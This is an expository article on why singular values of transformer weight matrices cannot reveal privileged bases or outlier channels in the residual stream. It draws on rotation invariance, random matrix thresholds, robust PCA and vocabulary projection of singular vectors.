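# Why the singular value decomposition of a single weight matrix cannot reveal a privileged basis in the transformer residual stream

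## The residual stream, singular values and privileged bases

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models, keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream and each entry a coordinate, or channel. The number of channels ranges from a few hundred in small models to thousands or tens of thousands in large ones.

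A few channels often hold values far larger than the rest. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports values up to 20 times larger than those in other channels. In models with about 6.7 billion parameters, the extreme values fell in six channels. Setting those six to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600 to 1000 percent.

Yet in *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) removed the outliers without changing the model's output. They rotated the residual stream, which means they described the same vectors with a different set of perpendicular axes and adjusted the weight matrices to match. A rotation (the term here includes mirror reflections) keeps all lengths and angles. Theirs mixes every old channel into every new one in equal amounts, so in a stream of 4,096 channels a lone value of 640 becomes plus or minus 10 in every channel. As a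 matter of linear algebra, the rotation also left every singular value of every rotated matrix unchanged.

Singular values are a standard tool for finding structure in a weight matrix, but here they are identical in a model with outlier channels and a model without them. How much this limitation matters depends on whether individual channels are meaningful, and transformer researchers disagree about that.

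### How layers use the stream

The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up in a table. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes everything after that as a sequence of reads and writes. A layer reads by multiplying the stream vector x by a weight matrix, and writes by multiplying its result by another weight matrix and adding the product to x. The stream at any depth therefore equals the embedding plus the sum of what all earlier layers wrote. An unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary.

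An attention layer moves information between tokens. It has several heads, each of which works in a small space, often with 64 or 128 dimensions. A head multiplies x by query, key and value matrices. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the value vectors. The output matrix maps this average back into the stream.

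A feed-forward layer processes each token separately. In the gated design of the Llama models, the gate matrix and the up matrix each multiply x to produce one number per neuron. There are usually several times as many neurons as channels. The layer applies a nonlinear function to each gate number, multiplies the result by the corresponding up number, and writes the products to the stream through the down matrix.

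With vectors written as columns, so that a layer computes Wx, the seven matrices face the stream as follows.

| Matrix | Layer | Rows | Columns | Side facing the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | Attention | Head dimensions | Channels | Columns (input) |
| Output | Attention | Channels | Head dimensions | Rows (output) |
| Gate, up | Feed-forward | Neurons | Channels | Columns (input) |
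| Down | Feed-forward | Channels | Neurons | Rows (output) |

*ARO* (2026), a paper on optimization methods, describes the query, key, value, gate and up matrices as consuming the stream and the output and down matrices as producing it. When vectors are written as columns, channel 100 of the stream corresponds to column 100 of a query matrix but row 100 of an output matrix. Some papers, including *QuaRot*, write vectors as rows, which swaps the two. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, searched 11 models for unusual channels by measuring column lengths in the query, key and value matrices and row lengths in the output matrix.

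### The singular value decomposition

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits that operation into independent pieces:

W = UΣVᵀ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The columns vᵢ of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the columns uᵢ of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The singular values sᵢ, on the diagonal of Σ, are non-negative and in decreasing order. Given an input x, each term sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ multiplies the component of x along vᵢ by sᵢ and adds that multiple of uᵢ to the output. The singular spectrum is the list of the sᵢ, without the directions uᵢ and vᵢ.

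Take the matrix with rows (7.2, 4.6) and (0.4, 7.2). Its singular values are 10 and 5. The larger one belongs to a term that reads along v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and writes along u₁ = (0.8, 0.6). The smaller belongs to a term that reads along v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) and writes along u₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Now feed in x = (1, 0):

- x extends 0.6 along v₁, which contributes 10 × 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.8, 3.6).
- x extends −0.8 along v₂, which contributes 5 × (−0.8) × (−0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, −3.2).

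The sum is (7.2, 0.4), which is the first column of the matrix, as it should be.

The matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 5) also has singular values 10 and 5, but it maps channel 1 only to channel 1 and channel 2 only to channel 2. The two matrices differ only in their singular vectors, so the singular values alone cannot distinguish them. The singular vectors of the diagonal matrix are localized, meaning that most of their squared length (here, all of it) falls on a few coordinates.

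### Why people look at spectra

One reason to compute the SVD is to find the directions that matter most. Keeping only the k largest terms gives the closest matrix of rank k (the Eckart–Young theorem). In the example above, the larger term accounts for 80% of the sum of squared entries (100 out of 125).

Another use of the SVD is to measure rank, the number of independent directions a matrix uses. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, an explainer written for interpretability research, gives the example of a 1,024 by 768 matrix whose rank is technically 768, although its singular values become small long before the last one. The explainer also presents the SVD as a way to look for directions in the stream that may have special meaning even if the individual channels do not. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* takes this approach, breaking feed-forward matrices into rank-one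 pieces and interpreting them without training an auxiliary model.

Spectra also allow a comparison with pure chance. Suppose an m by n matrix has independent random entries with mean zero and variance σ². Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, a set of lecture notes, derives what its spectrum looks like when the matrix is large. Write γ = m/n, and let λ stand for a squared singular value divided by n. For γ up to 1, the values of λ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, with density

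ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγσ²λ), between the edges λ± = σ²(1 ± √γ)².

The singular values of a random m by n matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ have an upper edge at σ(√m + √n). A random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with σ = 0.02 should have no singular value much above 0.02 × 128 = 2.56. If a trained matrix of the same size and variance has a singular value of 15, that value is an outlier and probably a result of training.

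*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) applies this logic to BERT, Pythia and Llama models, treating agreement with the law as a sign of randomness and deviation as a sign of learning. Unexpectedly, it found deviations among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. The law is only a rough baseline, however. Dewage and colleagues use it to divide attention weights into a random-like bulk and a learned remainder, but warn that trained weights are not Gaussian noise and that the bulk may also contain learned structure.

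This comparison also misses weak patterns, even in ideal conditions. Baron adds a single pattern of strength β, pointing along a unit vector v, to otherwise random data. The pattern produces an outlier only if β exceeds σ²√γ. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.3, a pattern of strength 1 gives an eigenvalue of 2.6, just past the edge at 2.40, while a pattern of strength 0.5 produces no outlier. These formulas don't depend on v, so a pattern confined to one channel produces the same outlier as an equally strong pattern spread over every channel.

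### Normalization

Layers do not read the stream raw. In most current designs a normalization step comes first, and it brings in some operations that treat channels individually. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, set out the two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then rescales each entry separately:

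LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ (xᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ

RMSNorm, which they proposed as a cheaper alternative, divides by the root mean square instead:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

Here d is the number of channels. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) states that RMSNorm, unlike LayerNorm, has no mean subtraction and no learned bias b.

The parts of these formulas behave differently under rotation. RMS(x) depends only on the length of the vector, which rotation does not change. Each gain gᵢ is a learned multiplier for one channel, so unequal gains treat the stored coordinates differently from any other set of axes. The mean subtraction in LayerNorm removes the component of x along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) but does not otherwise distinguish one axis from another.

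The gains are stored separately from the weight matrices, so the SVD of a stored matrix leaves them out. They can be included by folding, which multiplies column i of the next matrix by gᵢ and sets the gain to 1. Folding leaves the network's function unchanged but generally changes the singular values. In the diagonal example above, gains of 2 and 1 turn the singular values 10 and 5 into 20 and 5, and gains of 1 and 2 turn them into 10 and 10. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the gains before rotating, because rotating before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating after it only when RMSNorm applies no per-channel rescaling.

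### Privileged bases and privileged directions

A basis is a full set of axes for describing a space. In the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the architecture encourages the features a network represents to line up with its axes. Their example is an activation function such as ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately and sets negative values to zero. By this standard, the neurons of a feed-forward layer have a privileged basis, but the residual stream, queries, keys and values do not.

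Later work broadens the definition to include effects of training, so that a privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or training treats differently from randomly chosen axes. This broader definition is more useful here, but it can still cover two separate ideas. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. The same axes might recur across independently trained systems, or individual axes might line up with something a person can interpret, such as grammatical number or sentiment, and an axis could do either without the other.

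Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, proposed a test that needs no interpretation at all. It uses kurtosis, a measure of how heavy-tailed a set of numbers is. For the d entries of a stream vector, with mean μ,

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (xᵢ − μ)²]²

A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. (Some authors report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3.) If the stream has no privileged basis, each feature should point in a random direction. The entries of a random direction in a space of many dimensions look like Gaussian samples, and sums of Gaussians are again Gaussian, so the entries of the whole vector should have a kurtosis near 3. Even one outlier channel can raise the kurtosis sharply. If 4,095 entries are Gaussian samples and one more is 20 times their standard deviation, the kurtosis is about 35. A value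 well above 3 indicates a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out, because the features could have Gaussian activations.

A privileged direction need not lie along any coordinate axis. The clearest example comes from the unembedding matrix, which contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model's score for a token is the dot product of that token's vector with the final stream vector, so moving the stream along the token's vector raises the score directly. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, finds that in all eighteen models tested, the geometry of the stream is organized around the vector of the token the model currently predicts. Such a vector can have sizeable entries in thousands of channels. It matters because the model uses it to compute the token's score, and rotating the stream and the unembedding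 together would not change that.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports an experiment in which the unembedding is frozen. A rotation normally has no effect because the neighbouring trainable weights can absorb it. A frozen unembedding cannot, so the rotation becomes a real intervention. The paper lists per-channel gains as another obstacle to absorbing a rotation, but gains single out the coordinate axes, whereas a frozen unembedding singles out the directions of its vectors.

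### Three views of the coordinates

The oldest of the three positions is that the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues (2021) argue that every layer reads from and writes to the stream through linear maps, so one could rotate the stream and adjust all of those maps to match without changing what the model does. If this account is complete, singular values omit nothing important by being independent of the coordinates.

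Others hold that coordinates do matter and that spectra omit them. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2023 that real models have kurtosis far above 3, and they tentatively blamed Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size for each weight separately. Most recently, de Varda and colleagues compared the stored axes of 12 language models with randomly rotated ones and found that the stored axes matched other models, human brain responses and linguistic features more closely. The margin was small but consistent, and axes optimized for the match did better still, so they call the stored axes only "partially canonical".

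A third position treats outlier coordinates as an effect of large singular values. *S2D* (2026) bases a training method on this idea, periodically computing the SVD of each layer's weights and penalizing the dominant singular values thought to cause outlier activations. If this is right, the spectrum contains the cause of the outlier channels, even though it seemed not to reveal them. However, the rotated models in *QuaRot* keep all their large singular values and have no outlier channels in the stream, so large singular values cannot be the full explanation.

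## What a rotation leaves unchanged and what it erases

The rotated models in *QuaRot* keep their singular values for a reason that takes two lines to prove. Let W = UΣVᵀ be any weight matrix, and let Q and R be orthogonal matrices, which means that QᵀQ and RᵀR both equal the identity. Then

QWR = (QU) Σ (RᵀV)ᵀ,

(QU)ᵀ(QU) = UᵀU = I and (RᵀV)ᵀ(RᵀV) = VᵀV = I.

The columns of QU and RᵀV are still perpendicular unit vectors, so the first line is a singular value decomposition of QWR with the same Σ. This holds exactly for any W, trained or random.

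Conversely, if W′ = U′ΣV′ᵀ has the same shape and singular values as W, then W′ = QWR, where Q = U′Uᵀ and R = VV′ᵀ (taking the full, square versions of U and V). The singular values therefore determine a matrix only up to a rotation on each side.

### What stays fixed and what moves

A rotation also doesn't change anything that depends only on the singular values, which includes most of the summary numbers people compute from spectra.

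| Unchanged by rotation | Changed by rotation |
|---|---|
| Rank | Largest entry |
| Spectral norm (the largest singular value, s₁) | Row and column norms |
| Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared entries) | Kurtosis of the entries |
| Effective rank (for example, the sum of all sᵢ² divided by s₁²) | Sparsity (the share of entries that are zero) |
| The exponent of a power law fitted to the spectrum | Sum of the absolute values of the entries |

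The quantities on the right can change a great deal. One example is a pair of 1,024 by 1,024 matrices: the identity, and a matrix in which every entry is plus or minus 1/32, with the signs arranged to make the columns perpendicular. Both are orthogonal, so all their singular values equal 1. But the largest entry is 1 in the identity and about 0.03 in the other matrix. Zeros make up 99.9 percent of the identity's entries and none of the other's. The kurtosis of the entries is about 1,022 in the identity and about 1 in the other.

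The spectrum does limit the right-hand column. No entry, row norm or column norm can exceed s₁. For column norms, the Schur–Horn theorem gives the exact range that rotations can reach. In the earlier two-channel example, the squared singular values were 100 and 25, so rotations can produce any pair of squared column norms that add up to 125 and lie between 25 and 100. The first matrix in that example has 52 and 73, the diagonal one has 100 and 25, and another rotation gives 62.5 for both. Because some rotation makes all the column norms equal in a matrix of any size, a spectrum can rule out very long columns but cannot show that one column is longer than the rest.

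Rotating only the residual stream changes less than rotating both sides of a weight matrix. Each column of a query matrix W corresponds to one channel of the stream, so a rotation R turns W into WR. This preserves the row norms and the left singular vectors, which are in the head's own space, but changes the norm of each channel's column. An output matrix writes to the stream, so the rotation changes its row norms instead and preserves its column norms.

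### Where the information is lost

A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix W has 1,048,576 entries. Its SVD consists of 1,024 singular values and two sets of singular vectors, and each set takes 523,776 independent numbers to specify, which gives the same total. The full SVD loses no information, since multiplying out UΣVᵀ recovers every entry of W, including the large ones. But the singular values are only about a tenth of one percent of those numbers.

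An analyst loses information about individual channels by discarding the singular vectors and keeping only the singular values. The same loss is easier to overlook when the analyst keeps the vectors but uses them only in calculations whose results a rotation would not change.

Vocabulary projection is a calculation of this sort. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes multiplying an internal vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score per token, then interpreting the vector through its highest-scoring tokens. *Beyond Components* (2025) applies this to the singular vectors of matrices that combine a head's value and output steps. Some of these directions have top tokens related to gender or number, and scaling or swapping such directions changed which pronoun the model predicted.

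Let e be the unembedding vector of some token and v a singular vector on the stream side. The token's score is the dot product e·v. Rotating the stream by R replaces e with Re and v with Rv, and the new score is

(Re)·(Rv) = eᵀRᵀRv = e·v.

Rotation doesn't change any token's score, so the list of top tokens is the same in a model with outlier channels and in a rotated copy without them. Suppose v lies entirely on channel 100, so that each token's score is the 100th entry of its vector. In the rotated copy, the same direction may have equal-sized entries in every channel, but the scores are the same. The list may therefore show that the direction has to do with pronouns, but not that it lay on a single channel in the original model.

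Token scores do not depend on how a model numbers its channels, so they can be used to compare models that share a vocabulary. Channel 100 in one such model need not correspond to channel 100 in another. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) extends the projection into token scores from vectors to whole sets of parameters, and uses it to align the parameters of different BERT models with the same vocabulary.

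*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposes the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row per token, so each left singular vector is a list of token scores, and the method needs only the weights and the tokenizer. Rotating the stream multiplies the matrix on the right, which leaves the left singular vectors unchanged. These vectors contain information about one meaningful basis, the vocabulary, since a vector concentrated on a few tokens picks out those tokens. The stream's channels appear only in the right singular vectors.

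A rotation also leaves the overlap between singular vectors and activations unchanged, because it turns both together. *Small Singular Values Matter* reports considerable overlap between the singular vectors and the main directions of variation in the activations wherever the spectrum departs from the random-matrix law. This overlap is evidence that the departures are connected to the data, but it would be identical in a rotated model.

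The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* lists basis alignment as the main limitation of vocabulary projection. That is a separate issue, about whether intermediate layers use the same directions as the final layer. Rotating the whole stream would also leave unchanged whether they do. Recovering the channels requires looking at the individual entries of a singular vector, for example by measuring how much of its squared length falls on one coordinate.

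### Different patterns with the same top singular value

How much this matters is easiest to see in an example with numbers. Fill a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix X with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/32. By the formula given earlier, the upper edge of its spectrum is (1/32)(32 + 32) = 2. Now add a rank-one pattern θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and θ is the strength of the pattern. Take θ = 3 and place the pattern in two different ways:

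- In one entry. Both u and v lie on a single coordinate, and one weight grows by 3, which is 96 standard deviations.
- Over all entries. Both u and v have 1/32 in every position, and each weight grows by 3/1,024, which is 0.09 standard deviations.

Both matrices have a top singular value near 3.33, even though the first pattern is obvious from the weights and the second is not visible in any single weight.

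The general result comes from Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*. The core of the argument is short. Suppose X + θuvᵀ has a singular value z above the noise edge, with singular vectors ũ and ṽ. By definition,

Xṽ + θ(v·ṽ)u = zũ and Xᵀũ + θ(u·ũ)v = zṽ.

Solving for ũ and taking the dot product with u gives

u·ũ = θ(v·ṽ) [uᵀ z(z² − XXᵀ)⁻¹ u] + θ(u·ũ) [uᵀ(z² − XXᵀ)⁻¹Xv].

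In a large matrix, the second bracket tends to zero. The first tends to φ(z), the average of z/(z² − t²) over all the singular values t of the noise. It tends to this same average for every unit vector u, and this is the step at which the pattern's location drops out of the calculation. What remains is u·ũ = θφ(z)(v·ṽ). The same steps on the other side give v·ṽ = θφ(z)(u·ũ). Both can hold only if

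φ(z) = 1/θ.

For square Gaussian noise on this scale, φ(z) = (z − √(z² − 4))/2. This equals 1 at the edge, z = 2, and falls towards 0 as z grows. The equation therefore has a solution above the edge only when θ is greater than 1, and that solution is

z = θ + 1/θ.

With θ = 3, it gives 3.33. If the noise is Gaussian, all 1,024 singular values, not just the top one, have the same joint distribution in both placements. This is because rotating Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, and some rotation turns the one-entry pattern into the spread pattern. The same is true for any matrix size.

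The singular vectors do differ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also calculate the squared overlap between the top singular vector and the pattern, which in the square case is 1 − 1/θ², or 0.89 for θ = 3. So 89 percent of the top vector's squared length falls on one coordinate with the one-entry pattern, while no coordinate holds more than a percent or two with the spread pattern.

These formulas are for infinitely large matrices, but they are accurate at realistic sizes. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, compared similar predictions with simulated data with 1,000 variables and 2,000 samples. The predicted values of the two largest eigenvalues were 4.67 and 3.75. One Gaussian simulation gave 4.59 and 3.78, and one with entries of plus or minus 1 gave 4.67 and 3.76.

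### What stays below the threshold

Patterns with θ ≤ 1 produce no outlier singular value. This is a familiar limit on what anyone can extract from noisy data when the pattern is spread over the whole matrix, but it leads to stranger results when the pattern is confined to one place.

In this example, an added entry of k standard deviations has strength k/32, so it reaches the threshold only at 32 standard deviations. An entry of 16 standard deviations is clearly not noise when the weights are inspected directly. The largest of about a million Gaussian weights is normally around 5 standard deviations from zero, and the chance that any of them reaches 16 is less than one in 10⁵⁰. But the entry's strength is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the top singular value stays at about 2.

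The rest of the spectrum does little to reveal the large entry. The squared singular values of the noise sum to about 1,024, and this sum varies randomly by about 1.4 from one matrix to the next, which is more than the roughly 0.25 that the large entry adds.

The top singular vectors also miss the entry, because their overlap with it is zero at and below the threshold. Baron derives the corresponding result for covariance matrices and concludes that below the threshold, the leading component contains no information about the true pattern. The entry is still in the matrix, and all 1,024 terms of the SVD together reproduce it, but no single term contains much of it. A low-rank approximation that kept the largest tenth of the terms would retain less than half of it.

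In a matrix that reads from the stream, each column holds one channel's weights. An ordinary column of X has a norm of about 1. Adding a vector of length θ, unrelated to the noise, to one column again adds a rank-one pattern of strength θ, and the column's norm becomes about √(1 + θ²). The threshold is θ = 1, so a column must be more than √2, or about 1.41, times as long as the others to produce an outlier.

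The covariance threshold given earlier, β > σ²√γ, gives the same number. If each row is a sample and each column is a variable with variance 1, then in the square case one variable's variance must exceed 2 to pass it, which corresponds to a norm of √2. Baik and Silverstein prove this for real entries with a finite fourth moment, whether or not they are Gaussian.

Researchers call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who described it in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005). For complex Gaussian data, they find the full distribution of the top eigenvalue on both sides of the critical value. Below the critical value, the eigenvalue stays at the edge and, to leading order, fluctuates as it would in pure noise. Measuring the top singular value more carefully would therefore not reveal a column just under the threshold.

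A column 1.3 times the usual length would stand out in a list of column norms. In pure noise, column norms vary by only about 2 percent, and the longest of 1,024 would normally be around 1.07 times the average.

The following table lists the cases. Entries are given in standard deviations of the noise, column norms are relative to an ordinary column, and all values are approximate.

| Added to the noise | Strength | Top singular value | Largest entry | Longest column |
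|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.00 | 5 | 1.07 |
| One entry of 16 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 16 | 1.12 |
| One column, to 1.3 times its length | 0.83 | 2.00 | 5 | 1.30 |
| One entry of 96 | 3 | 3.33 | 96 | 3.16 |
| One column, to 3.16 times its length | 3 | 3.33 | 11 | 3.16 |
| A pattern over all entries | 3 | 3.33 | 5 | 1.07 |

In the last row, only the top singular value reveals the spread pattern. The largest entry and the longest column would not show it, so the spectrum is not always less informative than those measures.

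For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the threshold is (mn)^¼ standard deviations for a single entry and √(1 + √(n/m)) times the usual norm for a column.

| Rows × columns | Example | Entry threshold (standard deviations) | Column threshold (times usual norm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 4,096 | Query matrix, all heads | 64 | 1.41 |
| 128 × 4,096 | Query matrix, one head | 27 | 2.58 |
| 14,336 × 4,096 | Gate matrix | 88 | 1.24 |

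In a bigger matrix, a single weight can therefore grow larger without producing an outlier. The choice of matrix also matters for channels, since a channel read at twice the usual strength would produce an outlier in the query matrix of all heads together but not in the matrix of one head. Measuring column lengths directly, as Dewage and colleagues did in their search for unusual channels, avoids this problem.

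These results weaken the common inference that weights are random if their spectrum agrees with the Marchenko–Pastur law. For example, rotating a matrix of pure Gaussian noise X = UΣVᵀ into UᵀXV gives Σ, a diagonal matrix in which each input channel feeds exactly one output and 99.9 percent of the weights are zero. Σ fits the law exactly as well as X does. No one expects a trained weight matrix to look like Σ, but the example shows that agreement with the law is evidence about the singular values, not about the arrangement of the weights.

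### Low-rank and sparse at once

A matrix whose spectrum contains an outlier is usually described as having low-rank structure. This is correct when the outlier comes from a single large entry, since a matrix with one non-zero entry has rank one. Such a matrix is also as sparse as a non-zero matrix can be.

Mathematicians met this ambiguity when they tried to split a matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part. *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (Candès, Li and colleagues, 2009) first gives the example of a matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which is both sparse and low-rank, so the split has no right answer. Its next example is a sparse part whose non-zero entries all fall in one column, which also has rank one. An outlier channel would look like this in a weight matrix that reads from the stream.

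Candès and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the singular vectors of the low-rank part to be spread out, a condition they call incoherence. For a rank-one n by n matrix, the condition mainly requires that no squared entry of either singular vector exceed μ/n. A pattern spread evenly over all entries meets this with μ = 1. A one-entry pattern needs μ = n, and at that value their theorem gives no guarantee. The condition does not restrict the size of the singular values.

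Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009) make this independence explicit in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*. They define one number that is large when the row or column space of a matrix's low-rank part lies close to the coordinate axes, and another that is large when the non-zero entries of its sparse part are concentrated in a few rows or columns. If the product of the two numbers is below 1/6, their method recovers both parts exactly. This condition depends on the row and column spaces of the low-rank part and the positions of the sparse part's non-zero entries, but not on the singular values or the sizes of those entries.

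Both groups separate the parts by minimizing the sum of two penalties. The penalty on the low-rank part is the sum of its singular values, which no rotation can change. The penalty on the sparse part is λ times the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which depends on the coordinates. Candès and colleagues set λ = 1/√n, or 1/32 in the running example. For a noiseless pattern of strength 3, the penalties are as follows.

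| Pattern | Cost as low-rank | Cost as sparse |
|---|---|---|
| One entry | 3 | 0.09 |
| One column of equal-sized entries | 3 | 3 |
| All entries equal | 3 | 96 |

The method classifies the single entry as sparse and the spread pattern as low-rank. For the column, the two classifications tie exactly. An analyst who looks only at singular values is using only the first measure, and so cannot distinguish the three cases.

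Neither theorem applies directly to trained weights, because both assume that the matrix is exactly the sum of a low-rank part and a sparse part, and a trained matrix also has a dense bulk that resembles noise. The ambiguity does not depend on that assumption. Calling an outlier singular value "low-rank structure" is accurate, but does not show whether the structure involves one weight, one channel or the whole matrix.

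### Limits of the argument

The two-line proof covers one matrix and its rotated copies. The claim that a one-entry pattern and a spread pattern give the same spectrum compares two matrices with separate noise, so it relies on Gaussian noise having the same distribution after rotation, which is not true of other kinds of noise.

*The largest eigenvalues of finite rank deformation of large Wigner matrices* (Capitaine, Donati-Martin and Féral, 2007) studies the eigenvalue that separates from the rest when a pattern is added to a symmetric random matrix. As the matrix grows, this eigenvalue converges to a limit that depends only on the pattern's strength and the variance of the noise, not on where the pattern sits. Its random variation around that limit does depend on the pattern's position. The variation is Gaussian if the pattern is spread evenly over all entries, but it follows a blend of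 a Gaussian and the distribution of the individual noise entries if the pattern sits in a single diagonal entry.

This is because a one-entry pattern shares its position with a single noise entry, which adds to it directly. A spread pattern combines with an average over all the noise entries, which is nearly Gaussian whatever the individual entries look like. In *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues of deformations of Wigner matrices*, Capitaine, Donati-Martin and Féral (2009) found that, for a pattern with a single direction, the variation is Gaussian with the same variance for every type of noise if and only if the largest entry of the pattern's eigenvector shrinks to zero as the matrix grows.

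So eigenvalues can in principle contain a trace of whether a pattern is localized, but it would be very hard to use in practice. With a strength of 3 and 1,024 channels, the variation is a few hundredths around 3.33. Seeing the shape of that variation would take many matrices with the same pattern and fresh noise, and a trained model has only one sample of each weight matrix. The theorems are also limited to symmetric matrices, and weight matrices generally are not symmetric.

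A more practical limit is that only rotations preserve the spectrum. If an invertible matrix A stretches some directions more than others, AᵀA is not the identity and the proof fails. WA has the same rank as W, but each singular value can change by any factor between the smallest and largest singular values of A. The normalization gains stretch directions unequally in this way, so folding them into a matrix changes its spectrum.

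Attention heads are another example, because no nonlinear step separates a head's value matrix from its output matrix. Replacing the value matrix W_V with AW_V and the output matrix W_O with W_OA⁻¹ does not change what the head does. If A doubles every vector, the singular values of the value matrix double and those of the output matrix halve. The singular values of either matrix alone therefore do not identify the channels, and they depend on a scale that has no effect on the model's behavior. A cancels out of the product W_OW_V, the type of combined matrix that *Beyond Components* decomposes, so the product's singular values do not depend on that scale. But any rotation of the stream still leaves them unchanged.

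## The case for treating coordinates as arbitrary

Singular values don't describe individual channels. This matters only if the channels carry useful information, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to think they don't. Rotating every matrix that interacts with the residual stream leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

### Rotating a whole network

Pick any rotation R and replace every stream vector x with Rx. The embedding matrix W_E becomes RW_E. A matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WRᵀ, one that writes to the stream becomes RW, and the unembedding W_U becomes W_URᵀ. Each read then gives

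(WRᵀ)(Rx) = W(RᵀR)x = Wx,

so every query, key, value and neuron receives the same number as before. Each write adds R times its old contribution, so the stream stays equal to R times the old stream at every depth. The final token scores are W_URᵀRx = W_Ux, which are the old scores. As in *QuaRot*, RMSNorm does not get in the way after folding.

This freedom is unusual. Elhage and colleagues point out that even ResNets, the most similar image networks, apply nonlinear functions to the stream itself, and rotating the stream changes what those functions compute. In a transformer, the nonlinear functions are inside the layers, which read from and write to the stream through matrices.

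A rotation of 4,096 channels has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 free parameters, so every trained model of that width belongs to an approximately 8.4-million-dimensional family of models with identical outputs.

Elhage and colleagues describe some models without using the stream's coordinates. If one layer writes through W₁ and a later layer reads through W₂, the product W₂W₁ gives the direct connection between them, which they call virtual weights. Rotating the stream by R turns the product into W₂RᵀRW₁, which equals W₂W₁ because RᵀR is the identity. They also multiply out every path from input tokens to output scores in a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. The direct path is W_UW_E, a table with one row and one column per token, which mostly captures pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Each head adds two more token-by-token tables, one for which tokens attend to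 which and another for how an attended token changes the scores, so stream channels appear in none of the tables.

Suppose an analyst reports that channel 100 is important in some model. In a rotated copy, which gives the same answer to every prompt, channel 100 may have no special role. On this view, the finding reflects the arbitrary choice of coordinates used to store the model, and a good tool would not have produced it. The SVD meets this standard because its singular values stay fixed and its stream-side vectors rotate with the stream.

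The argument does not justify looking at singular values alone, though. Writing out the virtual weights with both decompositions gives

W₂W₁ = U₂Σ₂(V₂ᵀU₁)Σ₁V₁ᵀ.

Communication between two layers depends on the dot products between the directions the earlier layer writes and the directions the later layer reads. The layers communicate strongly along their top directions if these are parallel, but nothing passes between that pair if they are perpendicular. Rotating the stream doesn't change these dot products, and they can't be calculated from the two layers' singular values alone. There is therefore good reason to keep the singular vectors, even for someone who fully accepts the rotation argument.

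### Reading singular vectors as words

Beren Millidge and Sid Black started the practice of interpreting singular vectors in 2022, mainly with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks, each with a 16-head attention layer and a feed-forward layer. They computed the SVD of a feed-forward matrix, or of the product of one head's value and output matrices, and kept the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream. They applied vocabulary projection to each vector and judged whether its top tokens shared a theme.

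Millidge and Black estimated that 70 to 80 percent of the top 50 singular vectors were highly interpretable in the later blocks. In one head near the end of the model, the second singular vector gave words about writing, the third and fourth words about recordings, and the seventh words about social media. The first singular vector of a matrix usually gave only very common words. The same procedure on random Gaussian matrices produced no themes.

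These figures depend on judgment. Millidge and Black labeled 960 directions from the feed-forward input matrices by hand in about six hours, accepting a direction if roughly 70 to 80 percent of its top tokens fit a theme. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of each feed-forward matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, with a second prompt to check each label. The share of interpretable directions rose from 40–50 percent in early blocks to 80–90 percent in late ones. In the hand labeling, directions with smaller singular values were judged interpretable less often. GPT-3's labels showed no such decline, but Millidge and Black warned that GPT-3 tended to invent themes.

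An editing experiment gave firmer evidence. One singular vector in a late head had top tokens related to fire. In a prompt that called for the word "fire", subtracting that vector's term from the matrix lowered the word's probability more than subtracting other terms did. A single edit rarely changed the model's overall behavior.

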